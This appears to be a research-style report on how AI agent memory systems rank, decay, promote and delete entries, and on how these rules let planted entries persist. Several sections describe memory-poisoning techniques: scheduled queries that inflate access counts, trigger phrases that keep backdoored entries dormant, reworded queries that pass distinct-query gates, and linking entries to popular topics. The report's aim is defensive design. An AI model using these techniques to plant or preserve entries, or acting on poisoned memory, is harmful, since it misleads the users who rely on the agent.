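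The main experiment tests only this effect on trust. An agent wrote database queries for the 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past attempts with their grades, wrote a query, graded the result and stored it. The agent failed more often when it retrieved more attempts that were wrong but approved. This pattern held at every level of question difficulty, so hard questions alone are less likely to explain it.

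The paper models the loop with p, the share of approved entries that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = 0.32 + 0.38p. It approves 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, so the wrong share among newly approved entries is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

Starting from p = 0 and feeding each result back into the formula gives 0.28, 0.39, 0.43 and 0.44, and the series settles at 0.45. The observed share was 0.42. The researchers take 0.28 as the value without feedback and conclude that the loop made the store about 1.6 times as corrupt.

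That conclusion depends on the starting error rate of 32%, which applies to an agent that retrieves no wrong entries. Without memory, the same agent failed on 47.6% of the questions, and putting that rate into the formula gives 0.43 with no feedback. The result therefore supports the claim that wrong entries cancel much of the benefit of a clean memory, but not the claim that the loop made the agent worse than it would have been without memory.

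Self-graded memory slightly raised the share of questions the agent answered correctly, from 52.4% without any memory to 54.0%. The share rose to 56.9% when the researchers lowered the grades of suspicious entries, such as queries that crashed or returned nothing. The signs that an entry is suspicious come from running the query, so they don't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work.

Grading the entries again with a language model did much less. In a store of factual answers, the correlation between grade and truth started at 0.22. It rose to 0.28 when the same model graded several times and to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 graded instead. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. A nightly self-review by the same model would probably repeat many of its earlier misjudgements, though the paper doesn't test scheduled reviews.

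### When storing past searches helps

Feeding an agent's searches back into its memory isn't always harmful, and *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as an improvement. An agent sometimes needs several rounds of searching to find a piece of evidence. If it stores the question with the evidence, it can find that evidence in the first round when a similar question comes up.

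They tried this with three memory systems on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about simulated users' preferences. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 46.8% for SimpleMem, from 48.2% to 49.1% for MemoryOS and from 42.1% to 45.7% for Mem-T. On the test's 934 questions, that is about 1, 8 and 34 more correct answers, and only the last gain is large enough to mean much. The test used a single model. In a second benchmark, each history had only one question, so there were no earlier searches to learn from.

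The conditions were also favourable, because the simulated histories contained no planted text and each had about 25 questions on it rather than one query repeated by a timer. A stored search is useful when it helps the agent answer a new question by finding evidence that would otherwise be hard to find. After the first run of a fixed check, storing the same result again adds copies without making anything easier to find. If the agent stores a summary without its source, those copies can be mistaken for new evidence.

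Accuracy improved more when He and colleagues let each system search the original conversations alongside its processed memory. The gains on the same questions were 2.9 points for SimpleMem, 4.8 for MemoryOS and 6.9 for Mem-T. Access to the original text can restore details that the memory software lost. It also lets the agent check claims against something other than its own earlier notes, although it can't correct a claim that was false in the original.

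## Which caps and decay rules limit the effect?

A check that runs every half hour can access a planted entry 48 times a day, more than users' questions usually would. Designers can limit how much those accesses raise the entry's score, limit how long they count, or ignore accesses that come too close together. Each limit also discards some information about which entries people use.

### A maximum boost and a minimum for idle entries

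A hard cap limits an entry's usage boost, however often the entry is accessed. In the running example, the planted entry has a relevance of 0.70. The legitimate entry has a relevance of 0.80 and, with three accesses, a score of 0.91. With a maximum boost of 1.2, the planted entry can't score above 0.84, so no number of background checks will rank it above the legitimate one. Under the OpenClaw plugin's logarithmic rule, the planted entry reaches the cap at its seventh access, and later accesses don't increase its boost.

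The same cap doesn't protect a legitimate entry that nobody has recalled yet, because that entry scores only 0.80. A single recall would raise its score to 0.855 and put it back in front. Protecting an entry with no recalls would require a cap below 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14.

A cap of 1.2 lets an entry outrank others that are up to 1.2 times as relevant, so the right cap depends on how far apart real relevance scores are. In Mem0's small test, the best match was at most 1.17 times as relevant as the worst, so usage could have determined the whole order even with this cap.

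A cap gives an entry with seven recalls the same boost as one with 7,000. This drawback seems small, because when two entries have reached the cap, only relevance determines which ranks higher.

Capping the access boost does not limit the effect of recency, and the plugin's decay factor has no floor. A floor would limit how far an idle entry can fall, but keeping the legitimate entry above a planted one at the 1.2 cap would require a floor of 0.92. The plugin's decay factor reaches that value after two and a half days, so with that floor, decay would have almost no effect.

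Memory Decay's factor ranges from 0.3 to 1.5, but a narrower range may be enough. Mem0 introduced the factor to settle near-ties, such as the one between the two breakfast preferences, whose scores differed by about 0.25%. If the combined effect of access and recency were limited to between 0.95 and 1.05, it could still settle such ties, but no entry could outrank another that was more than 1.11 times as relevant. The planted entry at 0.70 would then stay below the legitimate one at 0.80, however long the legitimate entry had been idle.

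With a narrow range, an outdated entry still ranks above its replacement if it matches the query clearly better. Detecting and consolidating contradictory entries can resolve this.

### How much a logarithm helps

A logarithmic boost has no maximum, but it grows so slowly that a timer can't raise it very far. At 48 accesses a day, the plugin's boost is 1.98 after one year and 2.21 after ten. The multiplier makes a bigger difference than those nine extra years of checks. OpenMemory's rule, which multiplies the same logarithm by 0.3 instead of 0.1, gives 3.93 after one year.

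Lowering the multiplier also delays the early gains, which the logarithm alone doesn't do. With the plugin's multiplier of 0.1, the planted entry needs four accesses, or two hours of checks, to outrank a legitimate entry that has never been accessed. With a multiplier of 0.02, it needs about 1,265, or 26 days of checks. Genuine use would also count for less, with ten recalls by a user raising an entry's score by 5% instead of 24%.

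### Letting the count decay

Another option is to let old accesses fade. If the count has a half-life of h days, it loses a fraction (ln 2)/h of its value per day. An entry with r accesses a day gains r and loses n · (ln 2)/h, so its count n stops growing when the two are equal:

n = r · h / ln 2

At 48 accesses a day and a seven-day half-life, the count levels off at about 485. The plugin's rule turns that into a boost of 1.62, which gives the planted entry a score of 1.13. Decay alone therefore doesn't stop a scheduled query. It also barely delays one, because very little of the count fades in the first ten hours and the legitimate entry's count fades too.

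The table shows the boost at which an entry settles under the plugin's rule for different half-lives.

| How often the search returns the entry | Half-life of 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Once a day | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Once a week | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

A shorter half-life lowers every boost in the table but hardly changes the ratios between them. An entry that a check retrieves every half hour has a boost between 1.40 and 1.49 times that of an entry used weekly, whichever half-life the designer picks. The designer would need a half-life of about an hour to keep the planted entry below a legitimate one with no recalls, and the count would then no longer reflect what users needed last week.

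Limiting how often an entry's access count can rise works better. If the software counts at most one access per entry per day, the planted entry's count settles at about 10 instead of 485 and its boost at 1.24, giving it a score of 0.868. A legitimate entry that users need once a week scores 0.871, which is too narrow a lead to rely on, and one that nobody has recalled scores 0.80 and still ranks below the planted entry. An hourly limit, like the one Redis puts on updates to the last-access time, would be much weaker, allowing 24 accesses a day and a boost of 1.55.

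Decay can also make retrieval worse in ordinary use. *MEMOIR* reports that reducing the importance of older entries lowered recall of relevant evidence by 0.28 percentage points overall, but by 5.92 points on questions that combine facts from several conversations. Such questions often depend on an entry that has been idle for many sessions. The test applied decay to importance earned through answers, so the size of the loss may differ when decay applies to a count of appearances.

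### Making repeats count for less

Psychologists have long known that people remember material better if they space out their practice. A memory library called Cognitive Memory applies this to retrieval. According to Cognitive Memory's *Retrieval Boosting*, each direct match adds

0.1 · min(2, d/7)

to an entry's *stability*, where d is the number of days since the last access. Higher stability slows later decay, and its maximum is 1. A recall on the same day adds nothing or almost nothing, a recall after a week adds 0.1, and a recall after two weeks or more adds 0.2.

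Under this rule, an entry gains nothing from being recalled more often. If the software uses fractions of a day, 48 half-hourly checks add a total of 0.014 to the entry's stability, the same as one recall a day. Over a week, both add 0.1, and so does a single recall at the end of the week. The planted entry can still build up its stability, but it takes seven weeks to get from 0.3 to the maximum.

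If the software counts only whole days, the half-hourly check adds nothing, because each check resets the clock before a day has passed. A drawback is that the user's own recalls of a legitimate entry also stop strengthening it if the check returns that entry.

The same idea could apply to access counts. Suppose a recall d days after the previous one adds d/7 to the count, up to a maximum of 1, and the count has a half-life of seven days. The half-hourly check then adds one access per week. The planted entry's count settles at 1.4, its boost at 1.09 and its score at 0.76, below that of a legitimate entry that has never been recalled. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination against an attack. It may do little harm in ordinary use, since a similar spacing weight lowered evidence recall by only 0.06 points in the MEMOIR experiments.

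Cognitive Memory applies spacing only to stability. Every retrieval still adds a full 1 to the access count and resets the decay clock. Each new session in which the entry comes up also counts towards promotion to permanent memory, which requires three sessions along with other conditions. If each scheduled check opens its own session, a planted entry could meet the session requirement after three checks. A spacing rule therefore has to cover every value that a retrieval changes.

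### Giving rarely shown entries a chance

Caps and spacing slow the leading entries, but an entry that has dropped out of the top-k still needs a way back in. MEMOIR adds a bonus that is highest for entries the search has rarely returned:

bonus = 0.05 · √(ln(1 + t) / (1 + n))

Here t is the number of queries so far and n is the number of times the search has returned the entry. The formula comes from the study of *multi-armed bandits*, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and has a reason to try the less familiar ones. After 200 queries, the bonus is 0.115 for an entry that has never been returned, 0.058 for one returned three times and 0.025 for one returned 20 times.

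Adding the bonus to the plugin's scores at that point would raise the number of accesses the planted entry needs from 20 to 35. Half-hourly checks would supply the extra 15 in about seven and a half hours, so the bonus can't replace a cap.

In MEMOIR, the bonus offsets a different boost, which goes to entries whose words appear in the agent's answers. After each answer, the software measures what share of an entry's words appear in it and raises the entry's importance accordingly, up to a maximum of 1. This cap is loose because an importance of 1 roughly doubles the entry's similarity score. Importance also never falls. If an agent repeats a planted claim nearly word for word, the planted entry receives close to the maximum credit.

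*MEMOIR* tested the parts of this system on 1,905 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Without feedback from answers, the search put 58.82% of the relevant evidence in the top five. Importance credit alone raised this by 0.42 points, which could be chance. Credit plus the exploration bonus raised it by 1.13 points, or by 1.50 points when the software gave credit only for answers the model generated with high confidence. The pattern fits the idea that credit needs exploration to be useful, but the paper doesn't test the 0.71-point difference between credit with and without the bonus.

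None of these tests included planted entries, and the bonus would help a new one. After 200 queries, a planted entry with a similarity of 0.70 and no earlier retrievals scores 0.815 from similarity and bonus combined, while a correct entry with a similarity of 0.80 and 100 retrievals scores 0.811. In the full system, importance credit would usually keep the correct entry ahead. If an attacker stored many copies, each would still get its own bonus. When MEMOIR merges entries, the merged entry keeps the highest retrieval count among them, so merging duplicates doesn't create a new bonus.

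A bonus also can't help an entry that ranks too low to become a candidate. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found that in Mem0's system, needed entries that the search missed had a median rank of 139 out of 291. Their alternative reserves a fixed number of places in the context window for random entries, chosen so that each appears about equally often. With two such places, 90 queries and a pool of 32 entries, each entry appears five or six times. With independent draws, about a third of the pool would appear fewer than five times.

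These reserved places are filled at random, so an entry's boost has no influence on them. In a pool of 1,000 entries with two reserved places per query, a planted entry would appear in one of them once in 500 queries on average, however often a background check had recalled it. The remaining places still go to the highest-ranked entries, and most random picks will be irrelevant to the query. Behnam and Wang designed the method to measure how useful each entry is, and it improved those estimates moderately. The chance that a needed entry gets a higher estimate than an unneeded one rose from 54% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

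### Demoting entries that appear too often

A more radical remedy reverses the usage boost, so that frequent appearances lower an entry's score. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*. Their system, AMIE, multiplies relevance by

1 − 0.5 · n / (n + 3)

where n counts the appearances for which the system has marked the entry down. The factor is 0.75 at n = 3 and approaches 0.5 as n grows, so the penalty has a built-in limit. (The constants 0.5 and 3 are those of the controlled tests.)

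Hu and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which appearances to count. The simplest counts every one. Another asks a language model which of the returned entries don't belong, and the most elaborate uses a small model trained to make that judgement. They tested each method in five memory systems on three benchmarks.

The trained version improved answers in all 15 combinations, by 0.70 to 3.37 percentage points. Only two of the 15 gains have confidence intervals, and both are on LoCoMo, which also supplied the training data. Counting every appearance also improved all five systems on LoCoMo, but it lowered accuracy for three of them on GroupMem, a benchmark of workplace group chats.

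In a more controlled test with a keyword search, lowering an entry's score for every appearance raised the share of evidence found from 51.94% to 53.41%. The gain disappeared when the researchers instead raised the scores of frequently appearing entries by a comparable amount. This directly challenges the usage boost, because in these conversations an entry that kept appearing hindered the search more often than it helped.

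The rule does far more damage when it penalizes the wrong entry. Hu and colleagues set the counts of chosen entries by hand and measured how much evidence the search then found. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Count assigned | To competing entries in the top ten | To top-ten entries that hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.10 | −6.17 |
| 4 | +4.29 | −15.40 |
| 32 | +5.35 | −29.86 |

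Penalizing useful entries did roughly three to six times as much harm as penalizing their competitors did good, depending on the count. The rule helps overall in ordinary use only because it penalizes competitors more often. In searches crowded with entries that had appeared before, recall rose by 5.33 points if no earlier search had returned the evidence, but fell by 2.89 points if earlier searches had returned it three to nine times. The rule would therefore make it harder to retrieve an allergy record that the agent consults every week. Letting the counts decay over time reduced this problem and, with a suitable half-life, found more evidence than letting them grow indefinitely.

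Demotion lowers an entry's score as it appears in more searches, so a planted entry that a background check keeps returning drops in the ranking. After 20 appearances, the planted entry's score falls from 0.70 to 0.40, while the legitimate entry with three appearances scores 0.60. But the rule also favours new entries. If the legitimate entry has 20 appearances, it scores 0.45, while a new planted entry scores 0.70. If both then appear in every search, the planted entry ranks higher in the first nine. An attacker who can keep storing new copies can regain the lead with each new copy.

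Copies also weaken the rule without an attacker. When Hu and colleagues added ten copies of each conversation to the store, counting every appearance lowered recall by 1.2 points instead of raising it, because the competing entries it demoted were now copies of the evidence. Re-ingestion produces such duplicates, so a designer who wants to demote frequent entries would need to merge duplicates first.

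### Deleting entries when the store is full

Some systems limit the number of entries and delete one whenever the store is full. Like the ranking, the choice of which entry to delete can depend on use. *Least recently used* deletion removes the entry that has been idle longest, and *least frequently used* deletion removes the one with the lowest access count.

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives an exact condition for the first of these rules. In a store with room for C entries, an entry survives as long as the agent has touched fewer than C others since last touching it. With room for 500, a planted entry that a check recalls every half hour is safe unless the agent touches 500 others between recalls. An emergency contact that goes unused disappears once the agent has touched 500 others, which may take only a few weeks.

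Random deletion ignores use, so a background check can't protect an entry from deletion. If a store of 500 entries deletes 50 a day, any given entry has a 37% chance of surviving ten days and a 5% chance of surviving 30, whether it is a planted entry or an emergency contact. Entries of either kind would rarely last long without being copied.

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compared several deletion rules on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. The agent could keep 50 records of past attempts. Out of 100 tasks, it completed:

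| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 88 |
| Unlimited | 99 |
| 50 records, least frequently used deleted | 94 |
| 50 records, least recently used deleted | 96 |
| 50 records, random deletion | 96 |
| 50 records, TraceRetain with fixed weights | 99 |

TraceRetain, Reddy's own rule, scores each record by a weighted sum of features such as success, age, redundancy and the logarithm of its access count, and deletes the lowest-scoring record. The differences between the rules with 50 records are small enough to be chance, so the table doesn't establish that access counts are a bad guide to which records to keep. But random deletion did at least as well, so there is no sign that access counts are a good guide either.

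Reddy then added three failed attempts at the same task for every real record, so 75% of what entered memory was noise. The share of relevant records among the top five fell from 20.2% to 12.4% with unlimited memory and from 15.8% to 3.8% when the agent deleted the oldest record first. The share stayed at about 17% with a version of TraceRetain whose weights Reddy had tuned. Task success again differed too little between the rules to show which worked better.

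This result is weak evidence about planted entries, because the added records were labelled "failed" and TraceRetain lowers the score of failed records. An attacker would store a record marked as successful. If a background check kept recalling that record, its access count would also make TraceRetain more likely to keep it. Reddy acknowledges that the test favoured the method, and the published results for the noisy condition don't include deletion by access count or last use.

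Deletion is also riskier than a lower rank because the agent can't undo it. In *MEMOIR*, an independent model checked what two usefulness-based deletion rules had removed and found that 84% of 174 deletions under one rule and 64% of 404 under the other had lost information. Behnam and Wang explain that estimates of usefulness can mislead because an entry the search has never returned gets an estimate near zero, just like a useless entry.

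### Does forgetting remove planted entries?

There is only weak evidence that decay will deal with planted entries in time, even if an attacker's text has no lasting use. Attacks on Zang and colleagues' time-weighted retriever still succeeded about half the time or more after 100 further sessions.

Forgetting based on use depends on whether anything recalls the planted entry. An entry that matches a scheduled query never goes idle. By contrast, in *Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues design their trigger phrase partly to keep the planted entry out of the results when a query doesn't contain the phrase, so ordinary questions would not access it.

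A usage boost that multiplies relevance could suppress this kind of planted entry. If the trigger gives the entry a similarity of 0.90 and Memory Decay has lowered its factor to the minimum of 0.3, it scores 0.27. Any entry the agent has just used has a factor of 1.5, so it outranks the planted entry if its similarity is above 0.18. If the system instead adds the boost to the score, a small recency weight would leave the planted entry in first place.

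Attackers may also be able to prevent the decay. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the agent can send a query containing the trigger. If the search returns the planted entry, that query counts as a use and restores the entry's factor to about 1.5. In a store shared by several users, an attacker could do this every few days.

Cognitive Memory moves entries that have been idle for a long time to cold storage, which its vector search doesn't cover, but returns them to active storage if a link from another entry leads to them. A planted entry linked to a popular subject could therefore return to active storage without matching any query itself.

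Any decay rate that removes a dormant planted entry will also remove the record of a penicillin allergy that the user mentioned once, because both entries have the same access count and idle time.

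## Which retrievals should not count as use?

Caps and decay rules limit how much a counted retrieval affects ranking. A designer can also leave some retrievals out of the count, such as those triggered by a timer or those that did not influence the agent's answer. OpenClaw's developers, for example, changed which retrievals count at least twice in 2026.

### How OpenClaw promotes recalled notes

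OpenClaw's default memory, memory-core, is separate from the hybrid-memory plugin whose boost formula the earlier examples use. Memory-core keeps dated files of daily notes and a short permanent file called MEMORY.md. A background process called *dreaming* promotes selected notes from the daily files to the permanent one. Daily notes reach the model only if a search returns them, but OpenClaw normally loads the permanent file at the start of every session. A planted entry that dreaming has promoted can therefore reach the model without matching the user's question.

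In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)* described an optional feature that was off by default. The software recorded every search hit in the daily notes, together with the match score and a hash of the query (a short code computed from its text). At set times it scored each note by a weighted sum of four signals. The November version, OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, has six:

| Signal | Weight in April | Weight in November |
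|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Query diversity | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | none | 0.10 |
| Conceptual richness | none | 0.06 |

The weight on frequency fell by almost a third between April and November, but the new recurrence signal also rewards repetition. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, a search repeated every day could raise a note's score by as much as 0.34 in November through these two signals, compared with 0.35 in April through frequency alone. The change by itself therefore does little to limit the effect of searches run on a timer.

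A note must also pass three gates. OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference for the command-line tool, lists the default minimums as a score of 0.75, three recalls and three distinct queries. The nightly mode in April required only two distinct queries. Now that both counts have a threshold of three, the recall gate adds little, because a note returned by three different queries has been recalled at least three times. A note with no query diversity can still score 0.85, so the score gate wouldn't stop a scheduled search either. Most of the protection has to come from the distinct-query gate.

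The definition of query diversity has changed twice. In April it meant the number of distinct "query intents" that had found the note. A version from May, also called OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, counted distinct "query/day contexts". If that means the same query counts again on a new day, a daily job with fixed wording could have passed a three-query gate on its third day. The November version counts distinct *interactive* queries, which should exclude the job altogether. (The documentation doesn't spell out whether the gate uses exactly the same count as the signal.)

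According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a memory search ranks entries by multiplying relevance by a recency factor with a 30-day half-life and by an importance rating that a model assigns when it writes the entry. The access count isn't a factor, so recalling a note brings it closer to promotion but doesn't raise its rank in the next search.

### What OpenClaw keeps out of permanent memory

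Dreaming also learns from the transcripts of past sessions, but only interactive ones. It excludes scheduled jobs, heartbeats and subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task), along with any session whose type it can't determine. OpenClaw justifies this by citing unnamed "production audits" in which most automatically captured memories were runtime instructions, heartbeat noise or the product of recall loops.

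To prevent re-ingestion, OpenClaw marks text recalled from memory and removes it before dreaming processes a transcript. Its stated aim is "A fact recalled one hundred times stays one fact." This stops copies of a claim from seeming to corroborate it, but the hundred recalls may still raise the fact's frequency signal. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a similar rule for importing old conversations. If several contain the same claim, the software records every source but doesn't treat the repetition as extra evidence.

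Re-ingestion can easily happen by accident, as it did in Lore, a memory tool that passes requests between a client program and a language model. Whenever the agent searched its memory, Lore displayed a short line containing the exact query, then stored that line with the rest of the conversation. The next search for the same terms returned the line as a top result because it matched the query so closely.

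The code change *fix: strip recall marker text from temporal storage to prevent FTS echo* solved this by removing these lines before storage, while still showing them to the user. The fix is simple because the software writes the lines itself and can recognize their form. It wouldn't catch a recalled claim that the model restates in its own words in an answer. OpenClaw's removal of marked text probably has the same limitation.

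OpenClaw also bars some entries because of where they came from. It classes text from web pages, tool output and other people in group chats as untrusted, and excludes untrusted entries before it ranks candidates for promotion, so no number of recalls can get them promoted. A score penalty would be weaker because repeated recalls could make up for it. If untrusted notes lost 0.10 from their score, one that would otherwise score 0.90 would still pass the 0.75 gate.

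The exclusion works only if the software identifies untrusted text. When a tool labels its result as coming from the network, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes during the rest of that turn as untrusted. Tools that read local files don't add this label, so the agent's summary of a planted file in a code repository would keep its normal trust level. The label also stops affecting what the agent writes once the user sends another message. If the user then asks the agent to save what it has learned, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the note would presumably count as the agent's own unless another check traced it to the outside text.

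Most of these protections are recent. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for an August 2026 version, lists provenance-gated memory, dreaming by default and a fix that keeps heartbeat replies out of new dreaming memories. These documents describe how the developers intend the software to work, but don't report how many background notes or planted entries reached permanent memory before and after the changes. In OpenClaw's *Provenance*, the developers call the research they cite "context, not validation" and acknowledge that their gates don't guarantee immunity to every poisoning attack.

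### Does a background search still raise the count?

A system can exclude a session's transcript from promotion and still count the session's searches. Suppose a heartbeat searches memory and finds a note that the agent wrote during an ordinary conversation. The heartbeat's transcript isn't eligible for promotion, but the note is, because it came from an interactive session. The search adds one to the number of times the note has been returned.

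The November documentation explicitly limits only query diversity to interactive queries. It defines frequency as the number of "short-term signals" a note has accumulated. OpenClaw says the ranking signals come from memory recalls and the daily processing of notes, but it doesn't limit the recalls to interactive ones, so background searches may still raise a note's frequency.

Counting scheduled retrievals as use can decide whether a note is promoted. Suppose three of a user's queries have found a note, which is enough to pass the distinct-query gate. Its relevance signal is 0.8, its recency 1, its query diversity 0.6 and its conceptual richness 0.5. With a frequency of 0.3 and a recurrence of 0.2, the note scores 0.60 and fails the score gate. If a half-hourly check raises both frequency and recurrence to 1, the note scores 0.85 and passes.

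OpenClaw's design reduces the number of background searches. Its optional *active memory* feature looks for relevant memories before the agent replies, and OpenClaw says this feature doesn't run for heartbeats, other background runs or subagents. An agent may still call the search tool during a background task. Searches from the command line also count as recalls when dreaming is on, so a scheduled script could add to the count without appearing as a heartbeat.

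Dreaming is itself a scheduled task, and some of its activity counts as use. Before it promotes any notes, it reviews recent ones in two phases, called light and REM. Notes that come up in these phases receive what OpenClaw describes as a small boost that fades over time. The nightly review can therefore boost a note by repeatedly selecting it, although the size of the boost isn't given.

A clearer rule would apply the same filter to every value that a retrieval can change: the count, the last-access time, the number of days on which the note came up, and the number of distinct queries. If the rule filters only one of these, the timer can still raise the others.

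### Who decides that a query is self-triggered?

In OpenClaw, the software that runs the agent records the type of each session in a database field. Text in a memory can't change this field, so a planted entry can't make a heartbeat look like a conversation. Excluding sessions of unknown type is also the cautious choice, because a missing label then keeps text out.

OpenClaw's *admission policy*, which lets an operator exclude sessions from dreaming by source, has the opposite default. An operator might exclude sessions started by incoming Gmail messages, but OpenClaw notes that a session with missing metadata doesn't match any of these rules, so the policy won't exclude it. The policy also doesn't cover the search index for raw transcripts or direct edits to files, so an excluded session with permission to edit MEMORY.md can still write to it without any recalls.

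A label on a whole session can't separate background work from conversation when both share the session, as they do in the version of OpenClaw that Zhang and colleagues tested. Labelling each query would be more reliable. The software could set the label when a timer starts a task and pass it on to every search the task triggers, including searches by subagents.

In Lore, the program that sends a request is responsible for labelling it. Lore's developers noticed that the questions they used to test its memory were being stored there and affecting later searches. Another change, *fix: add amnesia mode and x-lore-no-store to prevent QA contamination in recall*, lets the test program mark a request so that Lore doesn't store it. Users can also switch storage off for a whole session. Marking requests suits test programs, whose developers know that the questions aren't real, but developers have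 to remember to set the mark in every program. Anyone who benefits from having a program's requests counted could leave the mark out.

Even an accurate label of what started a search doesn't show whether the search reflects a need. When the attacker is an ordinary user of a shared memory, as in *MAFIA*, the attacker's questions are interactive, so a rule that excludes self-triggered queries would still count them all as use.

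### Can different wording pass the distinct-query gate?

A check that always uses the same words counts as one distinct query, however often it runs, but small changes in wording can make it count as several. A hash normally changes when a single character does, so a check that includes the current time would produce a new hash on every run, unless the software removed such details first. A language model that writes its own search terms during each heartbeat would also vary them. The April documentation referred to distinct query intents, but the software recorded a hash, which identifies wording rather than intent.

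Counting only interactive queries removes both problems for background work, but not for conversations. The agent, not the user, usually writes the search query, and it may try several versions when the first result looks incomplete. A single request such as "Check how we release the billing service" could lead to three distinct interactive queries: "billing release steps", "deploy billing service" and "billing rollout procedure". Unless the software groups queries from the same request, one request could pass a gate that seems to require three.

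Software could instead compare queries by meaning. SurrealDB's *Caching and invalidation*, which documents the database company's agent memory, describes a system that can reuse an earlier chat answer if the new question's embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the earlier question's. Software could use the same test to count distinct queries, adding a query only if no earlier one was that similar. The three billing searches might then count as one, although a threshold that catches most paraphrases would also merge some questions that differ in meaning.

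Better matching wouldn't stop an entry written to suit many questions. InjecMEM's planted entry covers a whole topic, and Root chose conversations that many unrelated queries retrieve. Such entries would collect distinct queries faster than a legitimate note that answers one specific question, so a gate based on query diversity favours them. Requiring the queries to come from different days or different trusted users would slow these entries down, but it would also delay the promotion of useful notes in a single-user memory.

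### Recording a retrieval without rewarding it

SurrealDB updates a fact's access count and last-access time at each retrieval, but says that recall "does not currently change" the fact's importance score, so it doesn't have to decide which retrievals deserve credit. The score starts at 1.0 for facts about a user's identity, 0.8 for knowledge from documents and 0.5 for details from conversations. Conversational details then lose 5% of their score a day and knowledge loses 0.5%, while identity facts don't decay.

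A check that runs every half hour would retrieve a conversational fact 336 times in a week, but the fact's importance would still fall from 0.5 to 0.35, as it would if nobody had retrieved it. Neither a timer nor an attacker's repeated questions can raise its importance, and the operator still has a record of the accesses.

The drawback is that legitimate use can't raise a memory's score either. By default, a conversational fact drops out of current results after about seven days, even if the user has needed it every morning. A memory's initial category also matters more. A planted claim classed as part of the user's identity would stay at 1.0, while a correct fact from a document would fall to 0.59 after 60 days. An attacker would therefore gain more from influencing the classification than from asking the same question repeatedly.

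Popoto, a Python library for agent memory, makes finer distinctions. After the agent has answered, the application can report one of five outcomes for each retrieved memory. Popoto's *Metacognitive Memory Layer* defines them as follows:

| Outcome | Meaning or effect on confidence | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | Raises confidence | × 1.2 |
| Used | Informed the reasoning but not the response itself | none |
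| Deferred | The default when the application reports nothing | none |
| Dismissed | The agent set the memory aside | × 0.8 |
| Contradicted | Lowers confidence | × 0.5 |

An outcome of "used" confirms that the agent read the memory but leaves its strength, confidence and decay clock unchanged. "Deferred" discards the record of the read. If the application reports no outcome for its background searches, they have no lasting effect on the memory's strength. Wrongly reporting "acted" is a more serious mistake than reporting nothing, because a scheduled job that did so ten times would multiply the strength by 6.2 if no limit applied.

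Popoto describes its signals as mechanical, with no self-reporting by a language model. Its arithmetic fits this description, but the application still has to decide which outcome to report. The application could look for a memory's words in the response, which would miss paraphrases, or ask a model, which would bring back the model judgement that Popoto avoids.

### Rewarding only entries that contributed

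*Oblivion* (Rana, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses a component called the Recognizer to identify, after each response, which memories the agent used to write it. Another component then strengthens only those memories. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that such a rule could remove most of the credit that a plain access count gives to entries the agent ignores.

Access still matters in Oblivion's retention formula. The system groups memories into topic clusters and calculates each cluster's retention as

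R = exp(−n / S), with S = (U + F + ε) · T

where n is the number of turns since the last access, U is the cluster's learned usefulness, F measures how often the agent accesses it, T sets the overall speed of decay and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both U and F run from 0 to 1. With T = 10 and ε ignored, a cluster with U = F = 0.1 has a retention of 0.08 after five turns. Raising either U or F to 1 lifts this to 0.63. If F counts every access, frequent retrieval protects a cluster just as well as usefulness does.

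Since entries in a cluster share the same retention, a planted entry can also benefit from the legitimate entries around it. Agents that work in the background face another risk, because n counts turns instead of hours. If half-hourly checks counted as turns, they would add 48 a day. A cluster with U = 1 and F = 0.1 would then fall to a retention of 0.01 in a day without access, compared with 0.63 if the user's five messages were the only turns. Leaving background retrievals out of the use count isn't enough if background turns still increase n and lower the retention of other entries.

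Rana and colleagues report that their system gave better answers than the baselines on two benchmarks of long interactions, neither of which tests planted entries. On the noisy version of LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations, its accuracy with GPT-4.1-mini was 90.6%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler retrieval method. The systems also differ in how they organize and search memory, so these comparisons don't show how much selective strengthening contributed.

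A basic weakness of measuring contribution is that a planted entry also contributes when it succeeds in influencing the agent. A perfectly accurate Recognizer would therefore strengthen that entry, as would Popoto if the application correctly reported "acted". Contribution-based rules filter out entries that the agent retrieves but ignores, such as a backup notice that keeps appearing in unrelated searches. To withhold credit from a harmful entry, the system also needs information about whether the result was right, such as the failure counts in Simsek's Memory Worth.

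### When background work is real use

Some agents do most of their useful work without a user. An agent that looks after servers might run 48 checks a day and answer five questions. If each involves one memory search, a rule that ignores self-triggered queries discards 91% of the evidence about which entries the agent needs. If only a nightly job needs the instructions for restoring a failed backup, those instructions would never gain credit from use under this rule.

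OpenClaw's exclusions limit what the agent learns as well as which retrievals count. A scheduled job might discover that a server needs a particular restart order, or a subagent might find a way around a build error. OpenClaw lets these sessions save files for their task, but nothing they produce is eligible for promotion. The lesson can reach permanent memory through dreaming only if it also comes up in an interactive session. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a personal assistant, since it keeps out heartbeat noise, but it suits an agent that mostly works alone much less well.

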